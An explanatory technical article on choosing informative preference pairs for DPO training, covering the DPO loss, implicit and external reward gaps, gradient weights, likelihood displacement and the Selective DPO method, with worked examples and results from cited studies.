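# Which preference pairs are informative for DPO: loss, change in loss and reward gaps

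## Preference pairs, DPO and what "informative" can mean

Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) fine-tunes language models on pairs of responses to the same prompt, with one response in each pair labeled as better. Training raises the probability of the better response relative to the worse one. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues proposed it in *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) as a simpler alternative to reinforcement learning from human feedback, and developers of open language models now use it widely.

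Public datasets hold tens or hundreds of thousands of such pairs, which are not equally useful. The model has nothing left to learn from some pairs, and others are mislabeled. Researchers have therefore looked for signals that identify the informative pairs with little compute. The main candidates are a pair's loss, the change in that loss, and the difference between the rewards of its two responses.

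### Where pairs and labels come from

A preference pair is a prompt with two responses, one labelled chosen (the better) and one labelled rejected (the worse). The labels record only which response is better, so both may be excellent or both poor, and the chosen one may be much better or only slightly better.

In the simplest case, a person reads two answers and picks one. Human time is expensive, so many datasets instead use a reward model, a network that gives any response a single quality score. *Larger or Smaller Reward Margins to Select Preferences for Alignment?* (Huang, Wu and colleagues, 2025) used pairs of this sort, with answers written by language models and labelled better or worse according to scores from a reward model named ArmoRM.

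A strong general-purpose language model can also act as judge. The *LLM-jp-4 Technical Report* (2026) describes using gpt-oss-120b to rate several candidate answers to each prompt from 1 to 10 for helpfulness. The developers took the best answer as chosen and the worst as rejected. Before DPO began, they dropped every pair in which the best answer scored 6 or less or the two scores were less than 2 points apart.

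Much of the research on selecting pairs uses UltraFeedback, a dataset with labels from GPT-4. Cui, Yuan and colleagues (2023) gathered 63,967 instructions from six public datasets. For each instruction, they drew four models at random from a pool of 17, which ranged from open models with 7 billion parameters to GPT-4, and collected one answer from each. GPT-4 then received all four answers together, scored each from 1 to 5 on instruction-following, truthfulness, honesty and helpfulness, and gave written reasons.

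DPO needs pairs, though, not sets of four scored answers. The usual training version is "binarized". *When Weak LLMs Speak with Confidence, Preference Alignment Gets Stronger* (2026) recounts that its makers took the answer with the highest score as chosen and one of the other three at random as rejected, which gives about 61,100 pairs for training and 2,000 for testing. Because the draw is random, the rejected answer can be the worst of the four or almost as good as the best. Binarizing also reduces the four aspects to one verdict. *Helpful or Safe?* (2026) points out that where helpfulness conflicts with safety, the binarized label has to favour one of them.

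Labels like these are only moderately reliable. Cui and colleagues asked three students to judge 400 pairs, 100 of them from UltraFeedback, with ties allowed. GPT-4 agreed with a single student 59.7% of the time, compared with 33% for random answers. It agreed with the students' majority vote 68.6% of the time. The students agreed with one another about as often as with GPT-4, so much of the disagreement probably comes from close calls and differences of taste.

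*When Data Is the Algorithm* (Djuhera, Ahmed et al., 2025) compared the labels in five open DPO datasets with the scores of a separate reward model. In four of the datasets, including UltraFeedback, the scores matched the label in only 70–80% of pairs. In *PLC-DPO* (2026), a different reward model's scores contradicted the label in 22.9% of 8,000 held-out UltraFeedback pairs. Reward models also make mistakes, so these percentages don't measure how many labels are wrong, but they put perhaps a quarter of the labels in doubt.

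### The DPO loss

DPO rests on an older statistical model of comparisons, the Bradley-Terry model. It gives each response a hidden score, or reward, and makes the probability of a preference depend only on the difference between the two rewards:

$$P(y_w \succ y_l \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big)$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $y_w$ the chosen ("winning") response, $y_l$ the rejected ("losing") response and $r$ the reward. The sigmoid function, $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$, turns any number into a probability. Equal rewards give a probability of 50%, a reward difference of 1 gives 73% and a difference of 3 gives 95%.

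Before DPO, the standard procedure was to fit a reward model to the preference pairs, then use reinforcement learning to train a language model, called the policy ($\pi_\theta$), to produce responses with high reward. A penalty, scaled by a constant beta ($\beta$), kept the policy close to a frozen reference model ($\pi_{\text{ref}}$), which was usually the policy's own starting point.

Rafailov and colleagues used the fact that the best policy for this objective has a known form. It multiplies the reference model's probability of each response by $e^{r/\beta}$ and then rescales the results so that they sum to one. Turned around, the same relation gives the reward in terms of the probabilities: $\beta$ times the log of the ratio between the two models' probabilities, plus a term that depends only on the prompt. Bradley-Terry compares two responses to the same prompt, so the extra term cancels,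 and with it goes the need for a separate reward model. What remains is a loss that one can compute directly from the policy and the reference model. For one pair it is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\log \sigma\big(\beta \log \rho(y_w) - \beta \log \rho(y_l)\big), \qquad \rho(y) = \pi_\theta(y \mid x)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$$

The term $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ is the policy's probability of producing the whole response $y$ given the prompt $x$, and $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$ is the reference model's probability. The logarithm of their ratio, $\rho(y) = \pi_\theta(y \mid x) / \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$, is positive if the response is more likely under the policy than under the reference model, and negative if it is less likely. The loss depends on this logarithm for the chosen response minus the logarithm for the rejected response.

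Beta scales both terms, so a larger value makes a given change in probability affect the loss more. Gao, Li and colleagues (2025) set it to 0.01 in *Principled Data Selection for Alignment*. The sigmoid turns the difference between the terms into the probability that the model assigns to the label. The loss is the negative logarithm of that probability, so it is small when the probability is close to 1. Training minimises the average loss over all pairs.

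### Implicit and external reward gaps

The quantity $\beta \log \big(\pi_\theta(y \mid x)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\big)$ is called the implicit reward of a response because it is computed from the policy's probabilities rather than output separately. A pair's implicit reward gap is the implicit reward of the chosen response minus that of the rejected one. This gap is the expression inside the sigmoid in the DPO loss, so under the same model, a pair's loss and its implicit reward gap each determine the other.

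The external reward gap is the chosen response's score minus the rejected one's, with both scores given by a rater or by a reward model separate from the policy. *Adaptive Margin RLHF via Preference over Preferences* (Chittepu, Singhal and colleagues, 2025), for instance, uses the difference between two UltraFeedback scores as a rough measure of how strong a preference is. The external gap stays fixed unless the reward model or rater changes, whereas the implicit gap shifts during training and can differ considerably between two policies on the same pair.

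Many papers write "margin" for "gap", and "explicit" for "external". Their definitions also differ slightly. *Less is More* (Deng, Zhong and colleagues, 2025) leaves beta out of the implicit margin, which rescales the values without changing their order. Huang and colleagues take absolute values, which changes the order. If the policy strongly favours the rejected response, the pair has a large implicit margin by their definition. *Difficulty-Based Preference Data Selection by DPO Implicit Reward Gap* (Qi, Xu and Jin, 2025) keeps the sign, so the same pair has one of the smallest gaps.

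### Three meanings of "informative"

A pair can be informative in the sense that it causes a large update to the model's parameters. Rafailov and colleagues show that the more strongly the implicit rewards favor a pair's rejected response, the larger DPO's update. Qi and colleagues base their selection rule on this property, arguing that pairs with small gaps produce larger gradients and so offer more to learn. But a large update may not move the parameters in a useful direction.

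In a stricter sense, a pair is informative if it contains something the model has not learned but can learn. Mindermann, Brauner and colleagues (2022) drew this distinction before DPO existed, in *Prioritized Training on Points that are Learnable*. They noted that points with a high loss are often noisy, and that a model cannot learn to predict a random label from other data. Easy points need no more training once the model has learned them. Their method looks for points between these extremes. Gao and colleagues stress that a preference label can also be correct but depend on a distinction too fine for a model of a given size to learn.

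In one sense, a pair is informative if training on it makes the model give better answers to new prompts, which is what a developer ultimately wants. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Understanding Valuable Preference Data for Large Language Model Alignment*, define a version of this as a leave-one-out effect, the difference on validation data between a model trained with the pair and one trained without it. Computing this for a dataset of $N$ pairs takes $N+1$ training runs, which is impractical, so they estimate the effect from gradients. Even the estimate took about ten hours for 5,000 pairs and a model with one billion parameters, while scores based on losses and implicit reward gaps took five minutes. This difference in time is the main reason for interest in those signals.

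Most of these studies measure answers to new prompts with AlpacaEval 2. GPT-4 Turbo compares a model's answers to 805 instructions with a fixed set of answers from GPT-4 Turbo, and the score is the model's win rate. Because the judge favours long answers, *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues, 2024) added a length-controlled win rate, which uses a regression to estimate the win rate if both sets of answers were equally long.

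A large update can fail to improve the model. Suppose a prompt asks at what temperature water boils at sea level. One response gives 100 °C and the other 50 °C, but the annotator clicked the wrong button, so the pair lists 50 °C as chosen. Partway through training, the policy has learned from many other pairs to favour correct answers, and the implicit reward gap on this pair is −4. The loss is then $-\log\sigma(-4)$, or about 4.02. The gradient weight, the factor between 0 and 1 by which DPO scales a pair's update, is 0.98.

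If the pair were labelled correctly, the gap would be +4 and the loss and weight would both be about 0.02. The annotator's mistake makes the weight about 55 times larger, and the update pushes the policy toward a false answer. Enough passes over the pair might well lower its loss, but only because the model had memorised it. The model would be no better, and possibly worse, at answering new questions about boiling points.

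Huang and colleagues found a real pair much like this one in a public dataset. The reward model scored the wrong answer higher, with an external gap of 6.2, while the policy's implicit gap was −5.5. This pair would look like one of the most instructive in the dataset if judged by its loss alone.

The problem also affects groups of pairs. Zhang and colleagues trained two small models on 5,000 UltraFeedback pairs, estimated how much each pair helped on 3,000 validation pairs, and split the training pairs into three equal groups by that estimate. They then continued training on each group separately. On the lowest group, the training loss fell as usual, but the loss on 300 test pairs rose and the models ended up ranking those pairs in the wrong order on average. GPT-4 also labelled the test pairs, so the experiment measures how well the models agree with labels on unseen pairs, not how good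 their own answers are.

*Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) reports how a model's answers change when a growing share of UltraFeedback's labels is reversed. The win rate of ordinary DPO against a model trained with DPO on the clean labels fell from 50.0% with no reversals to 45.9%, 41.7% and finally 34.5% as the share grew.

Several studies report that training on 10 to 65% of a dataset can match or beat training on all of it, so selecting pairs can improve the trained model as well as reduce computing time. However, the studies keep different pairs. Qi and colleagues keep pairs with small implicit reward gaps, Deng and colleagues keep pairs with large implicit and external reward gaps, and Gao and colleagues keep pairs with a low loss under a model trained on other pairs.

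## How likelihoods set a pair's reward gap, loss and update

The DPO loss of a pair depends on four log-probabilities, those of its two responses under the policy and under the reference model. A response's log-probability is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens, so the log-probability of a few sentences can easily be −100 or lower.

### One pair worked through

Take an invented pair, with beta set to 0.1.

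| | Reference model | Policy | Change | Implicit reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chosen response | −125 | −120 | +5 | +0.5 |
| Rejected response | −110 | −118 | −8 | −0.8 |

The implicit reward gap is 0.5 − (−0.8) = 1.3, so the policy assigns the preference label a probability of σ(1.3) = 0.786. The loss is −log 0.786 = 0.241, and the gradient weight is 1 − 0.786 = 0.214.

The policy is still about seven times more likely to write the rejected response than the chosen one, even though its loss suggests it has mostly learned this pair. The log-likelihoods are −118 for the rejected response and −120 for the chosen one, a difference of 2, and $e^2$ is about 7.4. Under the reference model the difference was 15, which made the rejected response more than three million times more likely, and training has removed most of that difference. The implicit gap measures how far the policy has moved from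 the reference model in the direction of the label, not which response the policy now makes more likely.

Suppose the policy's log-probabilities were instead −130 for the chosen response and −128 for the rejected one. The changes from the reference model are then −5 and −18, and the implicit rewards are −0.5 and −1.8. The gap is 1.3 again, so the loss and the weight are the same as before. But training has now made the chosen response about 148 times less likely, rather than about 148 times more likely as in the first version.

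In *Unintentional Unalignment*, Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) named the second outcome likelihood displacement. By their definition, it occurs when training lowers both the loss and the average log-probability of the chosen responses. The DPO loss doesn't prevent this because it depends only on the difference between the changes in the chosen and rejected responses' log-probabilities.

### Loss, signed gap and weight give the same order

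The table shows how the quantities move together.

| Implicit reward gap | Probability of the label | Loss | Gradient weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | 0.119 | 2.127 | 0.881 |
| 0 | 0.5 | 0.693 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 0.881 | 0.127 | 0.119 |
| 4 | 0.982 | 0.018 | 0.018 |

The link between loss and weight takes two lines to derive. Write $\Delta$ for the gap, $L$ for the loss and $w$ for the weight. Since $L = -\log\sigma(\Delta)$, the probability of the label is $\sigma(\Delta) = e^{-L}$. The weight is one minus that probability, so

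$$w = \sigma(-\Delta) = 1 - \sigma(\Delta) = 1 - e^{-L}$$

When the loss is small, the weight $1 - e^{-L}$ is almost equal to $L$, which is why 0.018 appears twice in the last row. Among pairs that the model already gets badly wrong, large differences in loss make almost no difference to the weight. For example, moving the gap from −2 to −10 raises the loss from 2.1 to 10, but the weight only from 0.88 to almost 1.

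A pair's loss and gradient weight both fall steadily as its signed reward gap rises. For a given scoring model and beta, ranking pairs by highest loss, smallest signed gap or largest gradient weight therefore gives the same order. Selection rules that differ only in which of these measures they use may keep the same pairs.

The two rules are no longer equivalent if one takes the absolute value of the gap or if they use different scoring models. The weight is 0.5 at a gap of 0 and rises towards 1 as the gap becomes more negative, as Qi and colleagues' own formula for the limit shows. Yet they, arguing that pairs with small gaps are the most informative, place the maximum weight at a gap of 0, which is correct only among pairs with gaps of zero or more. Their rule sorts by the signed gap, so the pairs with the most negative gaps rank first, if the dataset has any. In these pairs, the scoring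 model rates the rejected response above the chosen one by the widest margin.

### The gradient, and why a high loss can produce a small update

The weight is only one of three factors in the update. The reference model is frozen, so differentiating the loss of one pair with respect to the policy's parameters gives

$$\nabla_\theta L = -\beta \; \sigma(-\Delta)\,\big[\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x) - \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)\big]$$

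The term in brackets is the direction that raises the chosen response's log-probability minus the direction that raises the rejected response's. Training moves the parameters along this difference, in proportion to beta and the weight. Rafailov and colleagues also tried removing the weight and found that this could cause the language model to degenerate.

With a single recorded label, the weight never reaches zero, so DPO keeps pushing the gap upward throughout training. If instead many people label the same pair and a share $\alpha$ of them prefer the first response, the average push towards that response is $\alpha(1-\sigma(\Delta)) - (1-\alpha)\sigma(\Delta) = \alpha - \sigma(\Delta)$. This is zero when the policy's implied probability that the first response wins, $\sigma(\Delta)$, equals $\alpha$. *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (2025)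 similarly states that a DPO step raises a single response's likelihood when its true probability of winning exceeds the one the model implies.

The size of the bracket does not appear in the loss. If two responses are nearly identical, almost any parameter change that makes one more likely also makes the other more likely. Their gradients are then nearly equal, so the bracket, which is the difference between them, is close to zero.

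For example, if both gradients have length 10, their difference has length 14.1 when they are perpendicular and 1.4 when their cosine similarity is 0.99. Say the pair with similar gradients has a reward gap of −2, which gives a loss of 2.127, and the pair with perpendicular gradients has a gap of 2, which gives a loss of 0.127. Multiplying each pair's weight by the length of its gradient difference gives 1.25 for the first and 1.69 for the second, so the first pair produces the smaller update despite having nearly 17 times the loss.

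Pairs of this type occur in tool calling, where a model writes a structured request to a piece of software. Cui, Yao and colleagues made rejected responses by inserting errors into correct calls (*Enhancing Tool Learning in Large Language Models with Hierarchical Error Checklists*, 2025). In one pair, the task is to find the area of a hexagon and the four largest numbers in a list. The rejected response differs from the chosen one only by an unnecessary `"n": 4` in the call to the area function.

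When they trained with DPO on such pairs, the gradient norm approached zero and both responses lost likelihood. They attribute the vanishing gradient partly to a reward gap near zero, but a gap of zero gives a weight of 0.5, which is substantial. Cancellation between the two responses' gradients explains it better. The loss on such a pair can stay near 0.693 because the model has barely been able to learn from it, and ranking by loss would place it above every pair the model has begun to learn.

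Conversely, a pair with a small loss can still produce a disproportionately large update. *Learning Dynamics of VLM Finetuning* (2025), a study of models that process both images and text, describes this for "easy negatives", rejected responses that the model can already tell are wrong. The weight on these pairs often does not shrink enough to suppress the gradient from the rejected response, which remains disproportionately large and noisy. Loss and weight therefore predict the size of an update only imperfectly.

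### Every pair starts at the same loss

The policy usually starts as a copy of the reference model. Rafailov and colleagues use a supervised fine-tuned model as the reference. If the model that generated the dataset's responses is unavailable, they first train a reference model to reproduce the chosen responses.

At the first step, each response has the same probability under the policy and the reference model, so all log-ratios and reward gaps are zero. Every pair has a loss of $-\log\sigma(0) = \log 2$, or about 0.693, so the initial DPO loss can't separate correct labels from wrong ones or trivial pairs from very subtle ones.

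Updates differ between pairs because the gradient difference varies, even though every weight $w$ is 0.5. A small step on one pair widens its reward gap by roughly the learning rate times $\beta^2 w$ times the squared length of the gradient difference. Early in training, a pair's loss can therefore fall quickly just because its two responses are easy to separate. Steps on other pairs also change its loss.

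Ranking a dataset by loss before training requires a scoring model that already differs from its reference. Qi and colleagues use a preference-trained model, with its checkpoint from before that stage as the reference. Neither has to be the model they go on to train. Gao and colleagues use models trained on other pairs. The alternative is to use an external reward.

Using a separate scoring model weakens one argument for selecting by gradient weight. A pair with a gap of −2 under the scoring model has a weight of 0.881, but when the new policy starts training, that pair and every other pair have a weight of 0.5. The score can still be useful if it predicts which pairs will be difficult for the new policy later in training, but that depends on how similar the two models are, which needs separate evidence.

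### What beta does to the spread of losses

In the worked pair, beta multiplies a difference of 13 (a change of +5 minus a change of −8). The table compares this pair with one that has moved equally far in the wrong direction.

| Beta | Loss at +13 | Weight at +13 | Loss at −13 | Weight at −13 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.630 | 0.468 | 0.760 | 0.532 |
| 0.1 | 0.241 | 0.214 | 1.541 | 0.786 |
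| 0.5 | 0.002 | 0.002 | 6.502 | 0.998 |

With beta at 0.01, the two losses are close together, on either side of 0.693, and DPO gives the pairs nearly equal weight. With beta at 0.5, it gives one pair almost no weight and the other nearly full weight. For fixed log-probabilities, changing beta changes the spacing of the losses but not their order. A rule that keeps the 20% of pairs with the lowest loss therefore selects the same pairs at any beta, but a threshold such as "keep pairs with a loss below 0.6" does not carry over from one beta to another.

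Small values are common. *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* (Pipano, Sabach and colleagues, 2026) describes 0.01 as a standard choice for its setting.

Beta also changes the model that training produces. To reach a gap of 2, the policy must shift the difference in log-probability by 20 if beta is 0.1 and by 200 if beta is 0.01. A policy trained with a small beta can therefore move much further from the reference model before the weights on its training pairs become small. Two scoring models trained with different betas have different log-probabilities and may rank the pairs in different orders.

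### Loss can fall while few rankings change

In the worked pair, the gap was positive although the rejected response remained more likely. Chen, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings*, studied how often this happens. They distinguished reward accuracy, the share of pairs with a positive implicit gap, from ranking accuracy, the share in which the policy gives the chosen response at least as high a probability as the rejected one. The worked pair counts as correct only under reward accuracy.

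They used DPO to train three small, older models (GPT-2, Pythia 2.8B and Llama 2 7B) on human preferences about helpfulness and harmlessness. The loss fell steadily, mostly because the gap widened on pairs that were already in the right order. When validation loss was lowest, the policy had corrected fewer than 10% of the pairs that the reference model had ranked wrongly. It corrected a substantial number only after it had begun to overfit.

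A short theorem explains the difficulty. Let $c$ be the rejected response's log-probability minus the chosen one's, both under the reference model. The policy ranks the pair correctly if and only if the pair's loss is at most $-\log\sigma(\beta c)$. For the worked pair, $c$ is 15 and $\beta$ is 0.1, so the loss has to fall to 0.201, and 0.241 is still slightly too high. If $c$ were 40, the loss would have to fall to 0.018. One can compute $c$ before training, when the DPO loss is still 0.693 for every pair, and use it to identify pairs whose order will be hard to reverse.

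Even perfect training need not reverse the order. If a share $\alpha$ of raters prefer the chosen response, the ideal policy satisfies

$$\log\frac{\pi^*(y_w \mid x)}{\pi^*(y_l \mid x)} = \log\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l \mid x)} + \frac{1}{\beta}\log\frac{\alpha}{1-\alpha}$$

In the worked pair, the first term on the right is −15. With beta at 0.1, the ideal policy makes the chosen response more likely than the rejected one only if at least 82% of raters prefer it, while with beta at 0.01 about 54% is enough.

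Finished models nonetheless fell well short of this ideal. Four publicly available models had ranking accuracies of 40–42% on the validation set of AlpacaFarm, an instruction dataset, whereas the ideal accuracies were 93–99% (medians over a range of betas).

Length accounts for part of the shortfall, because longer responses have lower total log-probabilities and chosen responses are often longer. Dividing each log-probability by the response's length raised the four models' accuracies to 53–54%, which is still poor. However, the paper does not recommend ranking accuracy as a measure of a model's quality. A policy can write good answers without correctly ranking two answers that other models wrote.

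Their comparison with win rates supports this caution. Early in DPO training of Pythia 2.8B, ranking accuracy and the win rate of the model's own answers rose together. As the weights moved further from the starting point, ranking accuracy kept rising and the loss on test pairs kept falling, but the win rate fell. A falling loss on test pairs therefore does not prove that the answers are improving.

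### How each response's likelihood moves

Later work has looked at the two log-probabilities separately. Yuan, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *A Common Pitfall of Margin-based Language Model Alignment*, worked out how far each one moves after a small DPO step on a single pair. Write $g_w$ and $g_l$ for the gradients of the chosen and rejected log-probabilities, and $C$ for the learning rate times beta times the weight. Then

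$$\text{change in } \log\pi_\theta(y_w \mid x) \approx C\,\big(\lVert g_w\rVert^2 - \langle g_w, g_l\rangle\big)$$

$$\text{change in } \log\pi_\theta(y_l \mid x) \approx C\,\big(\langle g_w, g_l\rangle - \lVert g_l\rVert^2\big)$$

The inner product $\langle g_w, g_l\rangle$ is large when the two gradients point the same way. Lowering the rejected response's likelihood then also lowers the chosen one's, and raising the chosen one's also raises the rejected one's. Subtracting the second line from the first gives $C\lVert g_w - g_l\rVert^2$, which is never negative, so the gap never shrinks. Three outcomes are possible.

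| Inner product of the gradients | Chosen response | Rejected response |
|---|---|---|
| Smaller than both squared lengths | Rises | Falls |
| Between them, with $g_w$ the shorter | Falls | Falls further |
| Between them, with $g_l$ the shorter | Rises further | Rises |

The gradient weight enters only through $C$, which multiplies both lines, so it affects how far the responses' likelihoods move but not whether they rise or fall. We therefore can't predict from a pair's loss whether training on it will make the chosen response more likely.

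Yuan and colleagues observed the likelihoods of both responses rising in some training runs and falling in others. The rejected response often had the larger gradient, which leads both likelihoods to fall. Chen, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Disentangled Preference Optimization Dynamics*, also found that the two gradients usually point in similar directions during fine-tuning. They attribute the problem to DPO using the same weight for both responses, and propose rescaling the two sides separately so that the rejected response's likelihood can fall without lowering the chosen response's.

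The direction can also change during a run. In *Stable Preference Optimization for LLMs*, Jian, Yang and colleagues (2025) tracked a small model, Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, and found that the chosen response's log-probability rose slowly and then declined, while the rejected one's fell throughout. The bracket in the first formula went from positive to negative during the run, as the theory predicts.

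Other studies report similar curves. In *Surgical Post-Training* (2026), which deals with reasoning tasks, the chosen reward stopped growing late in training while the rejected reward dropped steeply. In *ACPO* (2026), a vision-language model trained with DPO ended with a chosen reward of about +2, down from an earlier peak, and a rejected reward of about −25. About 25 of the 27 points in the reward gap therefore came from making the rejected response less likely. *ACPO* treats this as likelihood displacement, though a reward of +2 means that the chosen response was still more likely than under the reference model. The result would not count as displacement under Razin and colleagues' definition, which compares the end of training with its start.

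The logarithm is one reason so much of the reward gap comes from the rejected response. Suppose a chosen and a rejected response each have a probability of 0.10, and training moves both by 0.09. Raising the chosen one to 0.19 adds 0.64 to its log-probability, while lowering the rejected one to 0.01 subtracts 2.30. *Rethinking DPO* (2025) makes this point in general form and notes that training can minimise the loss through the rejected response alone, whatever happens to the chosen one. In the analysis of the loss surface in *Sharpness-Aware Minimization in Logit Space Efficiently Enhances Direct Preference Optimization* (2026), updates that push a response down make errors grow fastest along the directions in which the surface curves most, and this lowers the probability of preferred responses as well.

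Whether chosen responses keep losing probability seems to depend on the model and the data. Pipano and colleagues followed individual chosen responses over four epochs. With Llama-3-8B-Instruct and summaries of Reddit posts, 99.63% of the chosen responses that lost probability in the first epoch lost more in each of the next three. With Qwen2-0.5B-Instruct and UltraFeedback, the figure was 35.57%.

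On the Reddit task, the DPO model's win rate against the model from before DPO fell from 51.8% after one epoch to 45.0% after two and 34.7% after four. With a modified loss that limited the decline in the chosen responses' likelihood, the win rate stayed near 51%. This suggests that displacement contributed to the drop, but the modified loss also changes other things about training, so the comparison does not isolate displacement as the cause.

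When both responses in a pair lose probability, other responses must gain it. Jian and colleagues asked the Qwen model for 11 × 12 and sampled 500 answers. They trained it on pairs with five correct answers as chosen and five incorrect ones as rejected, leaving out the answer that was most likely before training. The correct answers gained probability and the incorrect ones lost it. The omitted answer also gained probability.

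Razin and colleagues call displacement benign if the responses that gain probability are as good as the chosen one, and catastrophic if they are much worse. They produced catastrophic displacement using a single prompt and one-word responses. When they trained OLMo-1B to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability of "No" dropped from 0.85 to as little as 0.01 on average, and "Yes" was among the words that gained probability.

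They found the same pattern in a more realistic setting, when training models to refuse unsafe requests. They sampled two answers per prompt from the model itself and labelled refusals as better. Because the models already refused fairly often, both answers were refusals for more than 70% of the prompts. On the training prompts, DPO lowered the refusal rate of Llama-3-8B-Instruct from 74.4% to 33.4% and that of Gemma-2B-IT from 80.5% to 54.8%. They think displacement is often benign in ordinary instruction-following, where DPO has a good record.

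They also proposed a score for finding the pairs responsible. A language model represents the text so far as a vector at each token. Let $h_w$ be the sum of these vectors over the chosen response, and $h_l$ the sum over the rejected one. The centered hidden embedding similarity, or CHES, is

$$\text{CHES} = \langle h_w, h_l\rangle - \lVert h_w\rVert^2$$

This score has the same form as the bracketed term in the formula for the chosen response's change, but with the sign reversed and these vectors in place of gradients. A high score predicts that the chosen response's likelihood will fall. Computing the score takes one pass of the model over the data and no training.

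To test the score, they ranked UltraFeedback pairs by CHES, took groups of 512 at five points in the ranking, and trained a separate model on each group. Training raised the likelihood of the chosen responses in the low-scoring groups and lowered it in the high-scoring groups, with larger drops at higher scores. Edit distance, which counts the changes needed to turn one text into the other, did not predict these drops. Raw CHES scores tend to be higher when the rejected response is longer than the chosen one, so they corrected the score for length before using it to filter pairs.

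In the refusal experiment, training on only the 5% of pairs with the lowest corrected scores made refusal rates rise instead of fall. Adding a supervised loss on the chosen responses also prevented the drop, but raised refusals less than filtering did. The pairs with high scores mostly contained two refusals or two harmful answers, and the initial DPO loss could not have identified them.

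## High loss: pairs not yet learned and pairs not worth learning

A high DPO loss means that the model's implicit reward is much higher for the rejected response than for the chosen one, and such a pair gets a large gradient weight. Another pass over a pair with a loss near zero usually changes the model very little. The pairs with the highest losses therefore seem the best choice for a developer who can train on only a tenth of a dataset.

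This reasoning holds if the label is right and the model can learn the reason for it. Many high-loss pairs fail one of these conditions, and several methods improve on ordinary DPO by dropping such pairs or giving them less weight.

### Four causes of a high loss

| Cause | Likely course of the loss as the model learns from other pairs | What would confirm it |
|---|---|---|
| Not yet learned | Falls | People agree with the label, and the model soon does too |
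| Wrong label | Rises | People agree on the opposite label |
| Ambiguous pair | Stays near 0.693, or goes higher if the label records a minority view | People disagree with one another |
| Beyond the model's capacity | Stays near 0.693 or moves erratically | People agree with the label, and a larger model learns it |

A single loss value can't distinguish these causes. A model that can't check a calculation may judge by length or tone instead, and can then strongly prefer the wrong response in a correctly labelled pair. The loss on that pair will look just like the loss on a reversed label. A falling loss doesn't prove that a label is good either, since models quickly learn some pairs whose labels look reversed.

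Ambiguous pairs can also be hard to tell from mislabelled ones. Suppose 70% of people prefer response A, and the model gives A a 0.7 probability of being preferred. If the only annotator chose A, the loss is 0.36. If the annotator chose the other response, the loss is 1.20, although nobody made a mistake. Several annotations of the same pair would reveal the split, but Huang, Zong and colleagues point out in *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback* that ordinary DPO treats pairs with high disagreement just like unanimous ones, and the model overfits to inconsistent labels.

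### Why the scoring model should not have seen the pair

The causes are even harder to separate if the scoring model trained on the pair, because it may have memorised the label. A pair with a reversed label can then have the same low loss as a pair whose preference the model could apply to new prompts.

Memorisation doesn't affect losses logged during a single pass, but these losses depend on when each pair came up. Every pair in the first batch has a loss of 0.693, while the loss on a pair in the last batch reflects everything the model learned from earlier batches.

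Held-out loss avoids both problems. The scoring model has trained only on other pairs, so it can do well on this one only by applying what it learned from them. A high held-out loss means that the model learned nothing relevant from the rest of the dataset, or learned the opposite of the label. A pair can therefore score badly just because it is unusual. For example, the only pair about Filipino grammar in a dataset may have a high held-out loss even though the model could learn something from it.

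### Selective DPO

Gao and colleagues have made the most thorough study of held-out loss as a measure of difficulty. They first tested whether difficulty is a stable property of a pair, using the learned step, which they defined as the earliest training step after which the pair's implicit reward gap stays above 0.4 for the rest of the run. At a gap of 0.4, the model gives the label a probability of 60%, and the loss is 0.513. With beta at 0.01, reaching that gap takes a large change in the policy, which has to shift the difference in log-probability between the two responses by 40.

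Learned steps were measured only on held-out pairs, so that the order of the training data wouldn't affect the result. The test used 300 UltraFeedback pairs and 40 training runs, ten for each of four models with 2 to 9 billion parameters. The runs used different random seeds and subsets of the data. Learned steps ranged from 1 to 948, and the models learned the pairs in much the same order from run to run.

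Finding a pair's learned step requires an evaluation after every update, which is too slow for a whole dataset. Held-out loss is a faster substitute. In each of the four models, the rank correlation between a pair's average learned step and its average held-out loss was about 0.93. Some of that agreement is expected, because both measures come from the implicit reward gap and averaging over runs removes random variation. Still, one loss measured at the end of training can replace a whole learning curve.

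Their selection method, Selective DPO, has three steps:

1. Split the dataset at random into two halves and train a model with DPO on each. Do this three times, which gives six scoring models.
2. Compute each pair's loss under the three models that did not train on it, and take the average.
3. Keep the pairs with the lowest averages and train a new policy on them, from the lowest loss to the highest.

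For UltraFeedback, they kept half of the pairs. The six scoring models together train on the equivalent of three passes through the dataset, and the final policy trains on half of it. The method therefore takes about 3.5 times as much training as one epoch of ordinary DPO, plus the scoring.

### What dropping the hardest pairs gains and costs

Gao and colleagues tested the effect of the hardest pairs by training four models of 7 to 9 billion parameters in three ways: on all pairs in random order, on all pairs from easy to hard, and on only the easier pairs in random order. They used UltraFeedback and a smaller, cleaner dataset of about 7,000 pairs from the company Argilla. They evaluated the models' answers to the 805 AlpacaEval prompts with the reward model ArmoRM.

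In the sorted runs, performance declined once training reached the hard pairs. On UltraFeedback, these pairs lowered the win rate by 9.4% across the four models. The easier pairs worked about as well shuffled as sorted, so most of the benefit came from leaving out the hard pairs. The runs used the learning rate that worked best for ordinary DPO, which if anything favoured the baseline.

The main results compare ordinary DPO on all of UltraFeedback with Selective DPO on half of it. GPT-4 Turbo is the judge. Arena-Hard is a second benchmark with an AI judge.

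| Starting model | Method | AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled | AlpacaEval 2, raw | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | DPO | 15.1% | 12.5% | 10.4% |
| Mistral-7B | Selective DPO | 27.1% | 28.9% | 17.0% |
| Llama-3-8B | DPO | 18.2% | 15.5% | 15.9% |
| Llama-3-8B | Selective DPO | 24.9% | 25.3% | 24.1% |

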